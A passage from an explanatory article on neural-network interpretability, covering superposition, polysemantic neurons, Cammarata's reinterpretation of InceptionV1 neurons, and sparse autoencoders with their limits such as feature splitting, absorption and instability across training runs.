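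These causes call for different summaries. If a layer has no more features than neurons, and each feature has its own direction, a change of axes may be enough to separate them. Under superposition, there are more features than axes, so no change of axes can separate them all. Researchers then need a dictionary with more entries than neurons, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE). If the neuron already detects one property, researchers only need a better description of what it detects.

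### The V shape

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and makes similar claims about large language models. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that several researchers were unconvinced.

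*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), describes the new evidence about the cat-and-car neuron. The old evidence relied on feature visualisation, in which an optimisation procedure generates a picture that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. The training images include so many cats and dogs that the procedure can add whiskers and fur even if the neuron responds to something else. Cammarata's team constrained the procedure to follow the way real images activate the neuron. They also looked for the images that suppress it most.

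They concluded that the neuron detects V shapes. Besides cats and cars, it responds to the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. The suppressing images help show what the neuron's weights pick out. But InceptionV1 uses ReLU, so if the neuron outputs zero for both a ball and an irrelevant picture, the next layer can't use it to tell them apart.

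The flames and the spray are the most persuasive part of this evidence, since a neuron that only combined cats with cars wouldn't be expected to respond to them. If the new label is right, a cat whose outline looks round in the photo should also activate the neuron less than a fox does. But "V shape" is a loose description, and someone looking for a V can find one in many pictures. The people judging whether the label fits would be less likely to do this if they didn't know where it came from.

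If the V-shape interpretation is right, the neuron is not an example of unrelated features sharing a neuron. This removes one piece of evidence for superposition but does not contradict the argument's premises. The layer may still represent more features than it has neurons, and cats and cars rarely appear together.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a feature. Suppose "cat face" and "car front" are both features, each with a direction that includes the V-shape neuron. A layer that represents enough such objects will have more features than neurons, which is all Elhage and colleagues mean by superposition. The overlap would still be superposition in their sense, even though there is a sensible reason for it. The V shape is evidence against the further idea that networks group things arbitrarily, an idea that had discouraged people from studying neurons directly.

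### Does anything read the car back out?

Storing a feature is only useful if something can retrieve it, as Wᵀ does in the toy model. Suppose a dog raises dog neurons 1, 2 and 3 by 1 each, while a car raises only neurons 1 and 2 by 1 each. A later neuron could recover the car by computing ReLU(neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 2 × neuron 3 − 1), which is 1 for the car and 0 for the dog.

Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination in which the car was supposedly hidden. According to Leiphone, his team traced gradients through the circuit and ablated parts of it. They concluded that the "dog neurons" detect things that directly face the camera and look symmetrical, as both dogs and cars do in many photographs. The neurons' visualisations were full of dogs because the training set has far more dogs than cars.

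A read-out of the combination by later neurons is stronger evidence than a new label, because it shows how the network uses the activations. Without a read-out, the car's effect on these neurons is no sign that the network stored a car there. But a read-out is hard to rule out, since many later neurons could each use a little of the combination.

The finding undermines the only circuit that *Zoom In* presented as superposition. Cammarata says he has never seen another such circuit and knows of none that has been published. One failed example in one network cannot show that superposition never occurs, but the field had relied heavily on this example, and it no longer supports the claim that real networks store unrelated features in nearly orthogonal directions.

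### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata attributes most remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation. A neuron starts by responding to one thing, and during training it extends to related things, then to things related to those. Leiphone gives the example of a neuron that starts with yellow rapeseed flowers. It extends by colour to other yellow things, by shape to round objects, and by setting to dogs in flower fields, and it eventually responds to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli might think the combination was arbitrary.

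An explanation of this kind can easily become unfalsifiable, because a person can connect almost any two things through a long enough chain of associations. Researchers can test it by watching the neuron during training. Recursive generalisation predicts that responses to the intermediate links appear before responses to the distant ones, whereas superposition would allow two unrelated responses to appear without any links. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture and followed the least understandable neurons he could find. He reports that they came to respond to new things that were reasonably close to what they already responded to.

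Even if he is right, someone using a label such as "rapeseed flowers" would wrongly predict that the neuron doesn't respond to broccoli. Knowing how the neuron came to combine the two helps a researcher understand it, but a complete description still has to include both.

### Retraining the network

Cammarata and his colleagues found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. Cammarata blames problems in the architecture that made the later layers overflow, and weak tools that made the result look worse. He retrained the network using the same model size and training data, but added architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, between 99 and 100% of the last layer's neurons were easily interpretable.

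He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks learned coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things in one neuron. The larger networks had several neurons in place of that one, each for a specific kind of car.

Leiphone reports a harsher test, in which Cammarata cut layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual stream, so information could not bypass it. All ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and loops and covered the range of ten earlier curve detectors, each of which had preferred a different angle.

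These results are relevant to the premise that features outnumber neurons. The toy model is given a fixed list of features, and its loss increases for each one it fails to recover. A real network's loss depends on its final output, so the network can learn broader categories instead, and the number of features it learns may depend on how many neurons it has. If so, a shortage of neurons need not lead to superposition.

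The test on layer 3b is less decisive than it looks, because the theory does not predict superposition in every small layer. Curves and edges appear in most pictures, and when features are common, the toy model represents only the most important ones. Curves at neighbouring angles are also similar, so merging them loses little information. A fairer test would shrink a later layer whose features are rare and unrelated.

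The result for the last layer shows that a good image classifier of this size can have readable neurons. However, the retrained network is not the original one, so its neurons do not show what the unreadable neurons in the original were doing.

### Features that no single neuron represents

Other studies of the original InceptionV1 found evidence that single neurons mix features. Researchers studying single neurons had found curve detectors for many angles, but not all. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the network's early layers and found curve detectors for some missing angles. The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into features that each responded to fewer things.

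The later layers consist of several branches that process the same input in parallel. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) trained SAEs on whole layers instead of single branches, because earlier researchers had found significant superposition across branches.

The missing curve detectors show that the network carries information about some angles in combinations of neurons. They are weaker evidence that it represents more features than it has neurons, because angle is continuous and a curve halfway between two detectors' preferred angles will partly activate both. An SAE with enough entries could give this pattern its own feature, although two neurons already describe it well. The split neurons are better evidence of unrelated features, unless the resulting features merely divide one broad category into narrower ones. Cammarata disputes the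 value of such decompositions. According to Leiphone, he found that SAE features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons.

### The Sparse Transformer

This dispute is hard to settle because nobody has a list of InceptionV1's true features. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small language model whose neurons are interpretable by design, then compressed one of its layers to see whether polysemantic neurons appeared.

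The model has five layers and learned from simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but a rule called TopK keeps only the eight largest activations at each token and sets the others to zero:

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

To measure how interpretable the neurons were, a language model described what a neuron responded to, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active or silent on new examples. Guessing gives a score of 0.5. The sparse model's neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 0.667 for an ordinary model with the same number of neurons. The gap between the two models with the same number of neurons shows that sparsity made the neurons more interpretable.

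Small circuits could also reproduce individual predictions. Eleven neurons preserved 95% of the probability of "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Ablating these neurons reduced the probability to a fifth.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons (the student) to copy the sparse MLP in one layer (the teacher). They measured each student neuron's average activity when a given teacher neuron was active, and converted these averages into shares. About 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of the total for a typical teacher neuron, whereas about 150 teacher neurons were needed to account for 80% of the total for one student neuron.

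One student neuron mixed four teacher neurons that seem unrelated. One responds to "own" and helps to predict body parts, another responds to "they" and helps to predict verbs, a third responds to "together" and helps to predict words such as "again", and the fourth responds to "upon" and helps to predict expressions of time. We would expect this kind of neuron if the superposition argument is right.

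The figure of 150 probably overstates the mixing. Eight teacher neurons are active at a time, and the measure attributes the student neurons' activity to all eight, even if only one is responsible. Teacher neurons that are often active together will therefore seem to share student neurons, whether or not they do. Korznikov and colleagues found such sharing, but we can't tell from their measure how much of it is real.

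The mixing appears not only in the activity but also in the students' weights, which are more direct evidence because they do the computing. For each student neuron, the researchers averaged its teacher neurons' weight vectors in proportion to their shares. This average had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the student neuron's actual weights, compared with 0.15 after shuffling.

This experiment tests whether superposition follows from the premises, using features that a model learned from text. It does not test whether ordinary networks satisfy the premises, because its setup guarantees them. The teacher has eight times as many neurons as the student, and only 0.1% of the teacher's neurons are active at once. The student is trained only to copy the teacher's output, so it has little room to use coarser categories, as Cammarata's small networks did. The two results are compatible. A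 network mixes unrelated features when it has to reproduce many fine distinctions with few neurons, but may not if broader categories are good enough for its task.

Two methods fitted the same model closely but did not accurately recover all its neurons. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the sparse MLP's output and a transcoder on the MLP as a whole. Both had 8,192 entries with eight active at a time, exactly like the MLP. The SAE's relative squared error was only 0.038, but the average cosine between a neuron's true output vector and the closest SAE feature was 0.465. The transcoder, which was trained to reproduce the layer's computation rather than reconstruct its activity, did better, with an error of 0.01 and an average cosine of 0.709.

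### Storing features and computing with them

The pentagon example stores features and reads them back out, but a neural network also has to compute with them. Elhage and colleagues found that a toy model could compute absolute values in superposition. A later toy model by Braun and colleagues (2025) appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. Its error was lower than one would expect from a model that computed 50 of the functions and ignored the rest.

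*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* disputes this interpretation. The model's noisy residual stream mixed its inputs, so the model was in effect trained to compute ReLU(x) + Mx instead of ReLU(x), where M is a matrix that mixes the inputs. The advantage grew with the size of M and disappeared when the researchers removed M. The neurons had also mostly learned the directions that belong to M's 50 largest eigenvalues, roughly those in which M has the most effect. The model was therefore probably using its neurons to approximate the mixing, not to compute twice as many functions as it had neurons.

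A solution built from M alone, using a variant of NMF, produced a similar pattern of errors but did not match the trained model, so M may not explain everything. The result does not affect the three premises, but it weakens the further assumption that a layer can process extra features as efficiently as it can store them.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, similarly distinguishes storage from computation. She expects a transformer near its full capacity to have something like superposition in its residual stream, which needs compression much more, but not in its MLP neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. She also cites a study that broke a model's weights into parts and found fewer active parts than neurons in the MLPs.

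The Sparse Transformer's student is a counterexample only in a narrow sense, because it had to imitate a much larger MLP. Linsefors's point about interference could also apply to InceptionV1, but her division between the residual stream and the neurons could not, because the original InceptionV1 has no residual stream. Its neurons have to do the computing and also carry everything that later layers need.

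## A one-layer language model: 512 neurons rewritten as thousands of features

Researchers who suspect superposition look for a dictionary with more entries than the layer has neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) built such dictionaries for a small language model by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on its activations. They credit earlier work, especially by Sharkey and colleagues. Much of the later work started from their detailed comparison of features with neurons. Other teams have since applied the method to commercial models, and some researchers now dispute that it was needed.

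The model is about the simplest transformer that has neurons, with one attention block followed by one MLP of 512 neurons. No layers come after the MLP, so a direction's effect on the next token is nearly linear and researchers can estimate it from the weights. The individual neurons looked hard to interpret. For example, one responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

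Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models whose neurons each responded to one thing by letting very few neurons be active at once. Many neurons still responded to several things, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose four kinds of text, A to D, are equally common and each has its own correct next word. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's next word perfectly and otherwise guesses among three words, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3 = 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2 = 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. Korznikov and colleagues later had more success with their Sparse Transformer, so such models tend to develop mixed neurons but don't always.

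### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a separate network with one hidden layer. It receives an activation vector x and has to output the same vector, but in between it must express x as a list of feature strengths f, most of which are zero:

f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts c, a fixed vector that the SAE learns, from the activation and multiplies the result by the matrix E. Each row of E belongs to one feature, so the multiplication gives each feature a score for how well the activation matches its row. The encoder then adds b, which has one number per feature. A negative number means the feature needs a higher score to get past the ReLU.

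The second line is the decoder. Each column of D is one feature's direction, with a weight for every neuron. The decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's strength, sums the results and adds c back. This gives x̂, the rebuilt activation vector.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise the average of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

over all the activation vectors, where n is the number of features. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the features, and λ sets how much it counts. Bricken and colleagues kept the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

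*Towards Monosemanticity* trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. It used SAEs, which have a simple encoder, partly because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself could not extract from its activations.

### An activation rebuilt from two features

This example uses a layer with four neurons and an SAE with six features. The activation is x = (3.2, 2.8, 1, 1), and c is zero. For simplicity, each feature's row in E is the same as its direction in D, although the two usually differ in a trained SAE.

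| Feature | Direction | Score | Entry in b | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 0.2 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | 0.2 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0) | 0.88 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | (0, 0, −0.6, 0.8) | 0.2 | −1 | 0 |

Only features 1 and 2 are active, so the decoder computes 4 × (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) + 2 × (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) = (3, 3, 1, 1), which has a squared error of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Activating features 3 and 4 at strength 0.2 each would remove this error. But if λ is 1, it would also add 0.4 to the penalty, which is more than the 0.08 it removes.

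The penalty also tends to make an SAE underestimate how strongly its features are present. Lowering the two strengths from 4 and 2 to 3.5 and 1.5 raises the error from 0.08 to 0.58 but cuts the penalty from 6 to 5, so the loss falls from 6.08 to 5.58.

### Why a longer list can give a shorter description

Replacing four neurons with six features shortens the description of each input, even though there are more features than neurons. We can describe the activation above by naming two features and their strengths instead of giving four numbers.

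Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, measure this by description length, the number of bits someone would have to send so that a recipient who already has the decoder could rebuild the activation. Each active feature requires B bits for its strength and log₂ n bits to say which of the n features it is. With k active features, the description length is at most about

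k × (B + log₂ n).

If B is 7, the example takes 2 × (7 + 2.6) = 19 bits, compared with 4 × 7 = 28 bits for the neurons. Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the formula to an SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on a typical token. The SAE needs 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 bits per token, whereas sending the 768 residual-stream coordinates directly takes 5,376. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the SAE, because the SAE recovers only 93% of the variance.

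The sender also has to supply the decoder once. At 7 bits per weight, the decoder takes up about 134 million bits, which the saving on each token would offset after roughly 34,000 tokens. For the 512-neuron layer, an SAE with 4,096 features gives a shorter description than the neurons do if no more than 188 features are active at once. Typical features in the study were active on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so probably far fewer than 188 were active at once.

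Doubling the dictionary adds only one bit per active feature, but very large dictionaries eventually become wasteful. In the extreme case, every possible activation has its own entry and only one feature is active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that this would take 13,993 bits for GPT-2, but their formula gives about 2,000. They seem to have multiplied by B instead of adding it. The corrected figure is still more than 1,405 bits, so their conclusion holds.

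They also trained SAEs on handwritten digits and compared the ones that had equal reconstruction error. The sparsest SAE's features looked like whole memorised digits, and the least sparse SAE's features looked like small fragments. An SAE of intermediate sparsity, whose features resembled pen strokes, gave the shortest description.

Short descriptions are not reliably easy to understand. Bricken and colleagues had tried a similar measure on their language model and found that it did not track how interpretable the features seemed. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, explain why a short description can be hard to interpret. If two concepts often occur together, an SAE can use one fewer active feature by giving the pair a single direction. The resulting description may be short and accurate but still mix concepts, as a polysemantic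 neuron does.

### Rating features and neurons

Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, scored features and neurons for Bricken and colleagues without being told which was which. He looked at the text that activated each one and the tokens it made more likely, formed an interpretation, and gave points for:

- his confidence in the interpretation (0–3)
- how well the activating tokens fitted it (0–5)
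- how well the tokens it promoted fitted it (0–3)
- whether any promoted tokens that did not fit had clearly different effect sizes (0–1)
- how specific the interpretation was (0–3)

The maximum score is 14 rather than 15 because the fourth point is available only if some promoted tokens do not fit. A polysemantic neuron can appear to have a single meaning if one examines only its strongest activations, so the team sampled evenly from weak to strong. Jermyn scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form any hypothesis about it, and the median feature interval scored 12.

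The gap is very large, but it is based on the judgement of one person who had worked on the project. He may have been able to guess which items were features, since features are active much more rarely. The rubric also gives points for specificity, which lowers the score of a neuron that represents a broad category. The team excluded 460 of the 4,096 features, or 11%, because they were never or almost never active. Almost none of the very rare features made sense, so including them would have lowered the features' scores.

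A score of 0 also depends on the tools available to the rater. Cammarata contrasts that score with preliminary audits of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a much larger model. He counts each neuron's positive and negative sides separately and estimates that about 90% of these sides have one main job. The audits used a different model and a different standard, so they do not show that the original ratings were wrong.

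Bricken and colleagues also automated the comparison. Anthropic's model Claude described each feature or neuron from examples, then used the description to predict its activations on new text. The predictions were more accurate for features. When asked to identify the tokens that a feature or neuron promotes, Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

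A control experiment shows that the second test is much more informative. The team shuffled the language model's weights, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. On the first test, the shuffled model's features had a higher median score than the real model's. Many of them were active on only one particular token, which made them easy to describe. Predictable activations are therefore no evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. On the second test, the shuffled model's features scored at chance.

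The descriptions were also less precise than the first test suggested. When the team weighted the test text to match how often each feature is active in ordinary text, many features' scores fell close to zero, while neurons' scores changed less. A feature that is active on one token in 100,000 is very hard to predict without false alarms.

### A feature for Arabic script

One of the features that Bricken and colleagues examined in detail responds to Arabic script. They chose it partly because a program can easily check whether a character is Arabic. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active. The feature also misses some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", where another feature is active instead.

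The feature's effects on the output match this description. Subtracting the feature from the activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When the team gave the model a list of the numbers 1 to 10 and set the feature to its highest observed value, the model's continuations changed to match the feature. Since training the SAE did not involve the model's output, these effects are good evidence that the model uses the feature's direction.

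No single neuron matches the feature. At least 27 neurons have a sizeable weight in the feature's direction, and the three largest weights are negative. The neuron whose activity is most similar to the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. On Cammarata's account, that mixture might simply be one broad category, but someone who studied only neurons would still have missed a distinction that the model makes.

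Neel Nanda repeated the study on a similar, open one-layer model and also found that most features (92%) involved many neurons. Another 4% corresponded closely to one neuron, and the remaining 4% to between two and ten.

Bricken and colleagues then trained a second model that differed only in its random starting weights. The second model's closest match to the Arabic feature had a correlation of 0.91 with it. Across all features, the median correlation with the closest match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The features are therefore unlikely to be specific to one training run, though both models learned from the same text.

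### How much of the layer the features capture

To test the features together, Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with activations rebuilt from the features. This preserved 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides, and 94.5% with the largest dictionary. They warn that these figures are generous because the baseline is a model with its MLP switched off. A model trained from scratch with a much smaller MLP could reach similar percentages.

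Features can also help explain behaviour over several words. One feature is active on words in capitals and another on underscores, and each raises the probability of tokens that activate the other. Together they help the model write variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. The features affect each other through the text the model produces, so this explains a pattern in its output without showing how one part of the network acts on another.

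### Larger models and new loss functions

It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the SAEs' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. But 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead (never active in a sample of 10 million tokens).

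In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) reduced the share of dead features to 7% in an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4. They started the encoder with the decoder's weights and added a loss term that trains dead features on the remaining error. Their results also show that the measure of preserved performance can be generous. Their SAE scored 98.2%, yet GPT-4 with the rebuilt activations predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computation used to train GPT-4.

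Gao and colleagues also replaced the L1 penalty with TopK, the same rule that limits the number of active neurons in the Sparse Transformer. Another variant, JumpReLU, gives each feature a learned threshold. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses JumpReLU with a penalty on the number of active features instead of their strength.

| Version | Which features are active | Sparsity term in the loss |
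|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Those with a score above zero | λ × total strength |
| Templeton and colleagues | Those with a score above zero | λ × total of strength × length of direction |
| TopK | The k with the highest scores | None |
| JumpReLU | Those with a score above their own threshold | λ × number of active features |
| JumpReLU in *Gemma Scope 2* | Those with a score above their own threshold | Squared distance from a target number of active features, times a constant |

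TopK and JumpReLU determine whether a feature is active separately from estimating its strength. Suppose features 1 and 2 in the earlier example also needed an entry of −1 in b to stay inactive on other inputs. The original SAE would give them strengths of 3 and 1, while TopK with k = 2, or JumpReLU with a threshold of 1, would keep their strengths at 4 and 2.

This improves reconstruction in practice. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared SAEs with about 32 active features on the small model Pythia-160M. The original type recovered 84% of the variance, and TopK recovered 90%. However, the original type's features were somewhat more consistent between training runs.

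### Use in 2025 and 2026

Mencattini and colleagues call sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a standard tool, and developers have released many for others to use. McDougall and colleagues published SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen models, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds SAEs for versions of Qwen3 trained to follow instructions. *D-Scope* (2026) applies the method to models that generate images. SAEs are therefore widely available, though these releases don't show how many researchers rely on them.

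A feature's effect is harder to identify in larger models than in the one-layer model. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculated which tokens each feature promotes in two Gemma 2 models and checked whether the top tokens formed a coherent group. Averaged over layers, only 24% of features passed in one model and 26% in the other. These figures depend on the chosen thresholds, and a feature that fails may have another function, such as changing what the next layer attends to. A description of the text that activates the feature would not reveal such a function.

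## Dictionaries of different sizes: whether features are the network's own units

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features on the same 512 neurons, and the method doesn't determine which size is correct. The choice of size would matter little if all large enough dictionaries learned the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no other set would do as well), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

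Some uses of features depend on these properties. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, note that some researchers hope to list all of a model's features to check that the model will never lie. An incomplete list could not show this. A layer's neurons, by contrast, are unique and complete by construction, since everyone who examines the same network finds the same neurons, and together their activations determine what the layer passes on. But polysemantic neurons do not seem to be atomic.

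### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues trained eight sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on one layer of GPT-2 Small's residual stream, with 768 to 98,304 features. They also used two published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. To compare SAEs of two sizes, they added features from the larger one to the smaller one and checked whether the smaller one's reconstructions improved, a procedure they call stitching.

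For example, suppose an activation is (3, 2) and the smaller SAE has a single feature with the direction (1, 0). It reconstructs the activation as (3, 0), with a squared error of 4. The larger SAE has this feature and another with the direction (0, 1). Adding the second feature to the smaller SAE at strength 2 removes the error, so it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. Adding the larger SAE's copy of the first feature instead gives (6, 0) and raises the error to 13, because the same component is counted twice. Leask and colleagues call a feature like the second one a novel feature. They swap duplicates for their counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of adding them.

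Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. Adding these 657 features to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it is active, the smallest SAE's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rises only from 2.23 to 2.52, so the smallest SAE is missing information that this feature captures.

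There was no sign that the larger dictionaries were complete either. Doubling the dictionary from 768 features cut the error by 18%, and doubling it from 49,152 features still cut it by 6%. Some of this improvement may come from finer approximations of features the smaller SAE already had, so we cannot tell from the error alone how many features are missing.

### Splitting features and combining them

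A larger dictionary also divides the features of a smaller one, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger dictionary it split into three features, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. This suggests that larger dictionaries bring researchers closer to the smallest units.

Leask and colleagues also found the opposite, with some features in the larger SAEs resembling several features in a smaller one, as if the larger SAE had combined them. They illustrate the reason with coloured shapes. Suppose a network has directions for three colours and three shapes, all of length 1 and at right angles. A small dictionary can represent them with six features. For a blue square, "blue" and "square" are each active at strength 1, so the total strength, which training penalises, is 2. A larger dictionary can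 have a feature for each of the nine combinations. Its "blue square" feature points halfway between the two directions and reconstructs the same activation at a strength of 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but training favours the nine combinations because their penalty is lower.

To take such combinations apart, Leask and colleagues built a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on another SAE's feature directions instead of a network's activations. They trained it on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 SAE, and it learned 2,304 smaller components, about four of which were active for each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into components for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A feature for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

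Given only descriptions of a feature's components, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The components also closely resembled the features of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2. Features in a large dictionary can therefore be roughly described as mixtures of features from a small one.

This breakdown is only approximate, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, discusses a similar problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about definitions. If the meaning of "red" consists of "coloured" and something else, that something else must already pick out a colour, so "coloured" adds nothing. Similarly, if the unexplained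 part of the Einstein direction were enough to identify him, "scientist" and "German" might be associated with the feature rather than parts of it.

Grindrod also gives a reason not to infer that something is made of certain parts just because it can be reconstructed from them. If someone printed every English word on its own sheet and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be interchangeable. One could rebuild the words from a stock of these columns, but the columns would not be parts of the words' meanings. Likewise, the meta-SAE's results count against the claim that SAE features are indivisible, but they do not show that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from the components the meta-SAE finds.

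### A detector that misses "short"

The saving that favours "blue square" can also leave gaps in a feature. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how Gemma 2 2B names the first letter of a word, a task whose answers are easy to check. In one published SAE, a feature seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not activate on "short", where a feature for that specific word was active instead.

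The information was still present in the network, since a linear probe trained on the same activations correctly classified "short" as starting with S. The "short" feature pointed slightly in the probe's direction, and it was so strongly active that it contributed about as much in that direction as the S feature normally did. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the letter. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the probe's direction from the feature, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. They call this feature absorption, because the specific feature carries the information that the general one normally would.

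Absorption occurs because "short" always starts with S. The SAE can use two features for the word, or it can include "starts with S" in the "short" feature and turn off the general "starts with S" feature for that word. In a toy model with four features at right angles, an SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE learned a version of the general feature that did not activate when the specific one was present.

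Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Absorption is a greater problem than splitting because a researcher can find the three base64 features and use them together, but nobody would guess from the label "starts with S" that the feature doesn't activate on "short". A monitor built on a feature for deception could miss some cases in the same way.

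### Changing only the random seed

Dictionaries can differ even when they are the same size. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. When the SAEs had 32,768 features and were trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, only 42% of one SAE's features had a close counterpart in the other. For SAEs with 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. One Pythia SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The best match in the other SAE responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of features still appeared in only one.

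Leask and colleagues found that 94% of features matched between SAEs of equal size, far more than Paulo and Belrose did. This is partly because Leask and colleagues compared only the features' directions, while Paulo and Belrose required the encoder rows to match as well. Leask and colleagues also used SAEs that penalise total activation strength, whereas Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK SAEs, which they found less consistent between seeds. Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries were also generally larger, which lowers the overlap further.

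In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, to examine the inconsistent features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but many features almost always reappeared and a smaller group almost never did. These unstable features tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower activity.

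Together, the unstable features covered similar regions of the activation space in different SAEs, which suggests they were not just noise. Similarly, in the four-neuron example, components A and B describe the same plane as C and D, although the individual directions differ. Considerable overlap is expected anyway, because the unstable features' effective number of dimensions was about 60% of the total, and any two regions that large would overlap. But a classifier trained to pick out one SAE's unstable features from their directions worked about as well on another SAE, which is better evidence that the regions are similar.

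If Gerasimov and colleagues are right, a researcher can learn little from a single unstable feature, but the region it belongs to may still be worth studying. Stability doesn't prove that a feature is important either, since all the SAEs have the same training objective and could share the same errors, such as absorption, which can affect even features that reappear every time.

### What the features leave out

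An SAE divides each activation vector x into a reconstruction x̂ and an error e = x − x̂. The features describe only x̂. To find out how much e matters, researchers run the network with x̂ in place of x and measure how much worse it predicts text. They usually report the result as a share of the damage from ablation:
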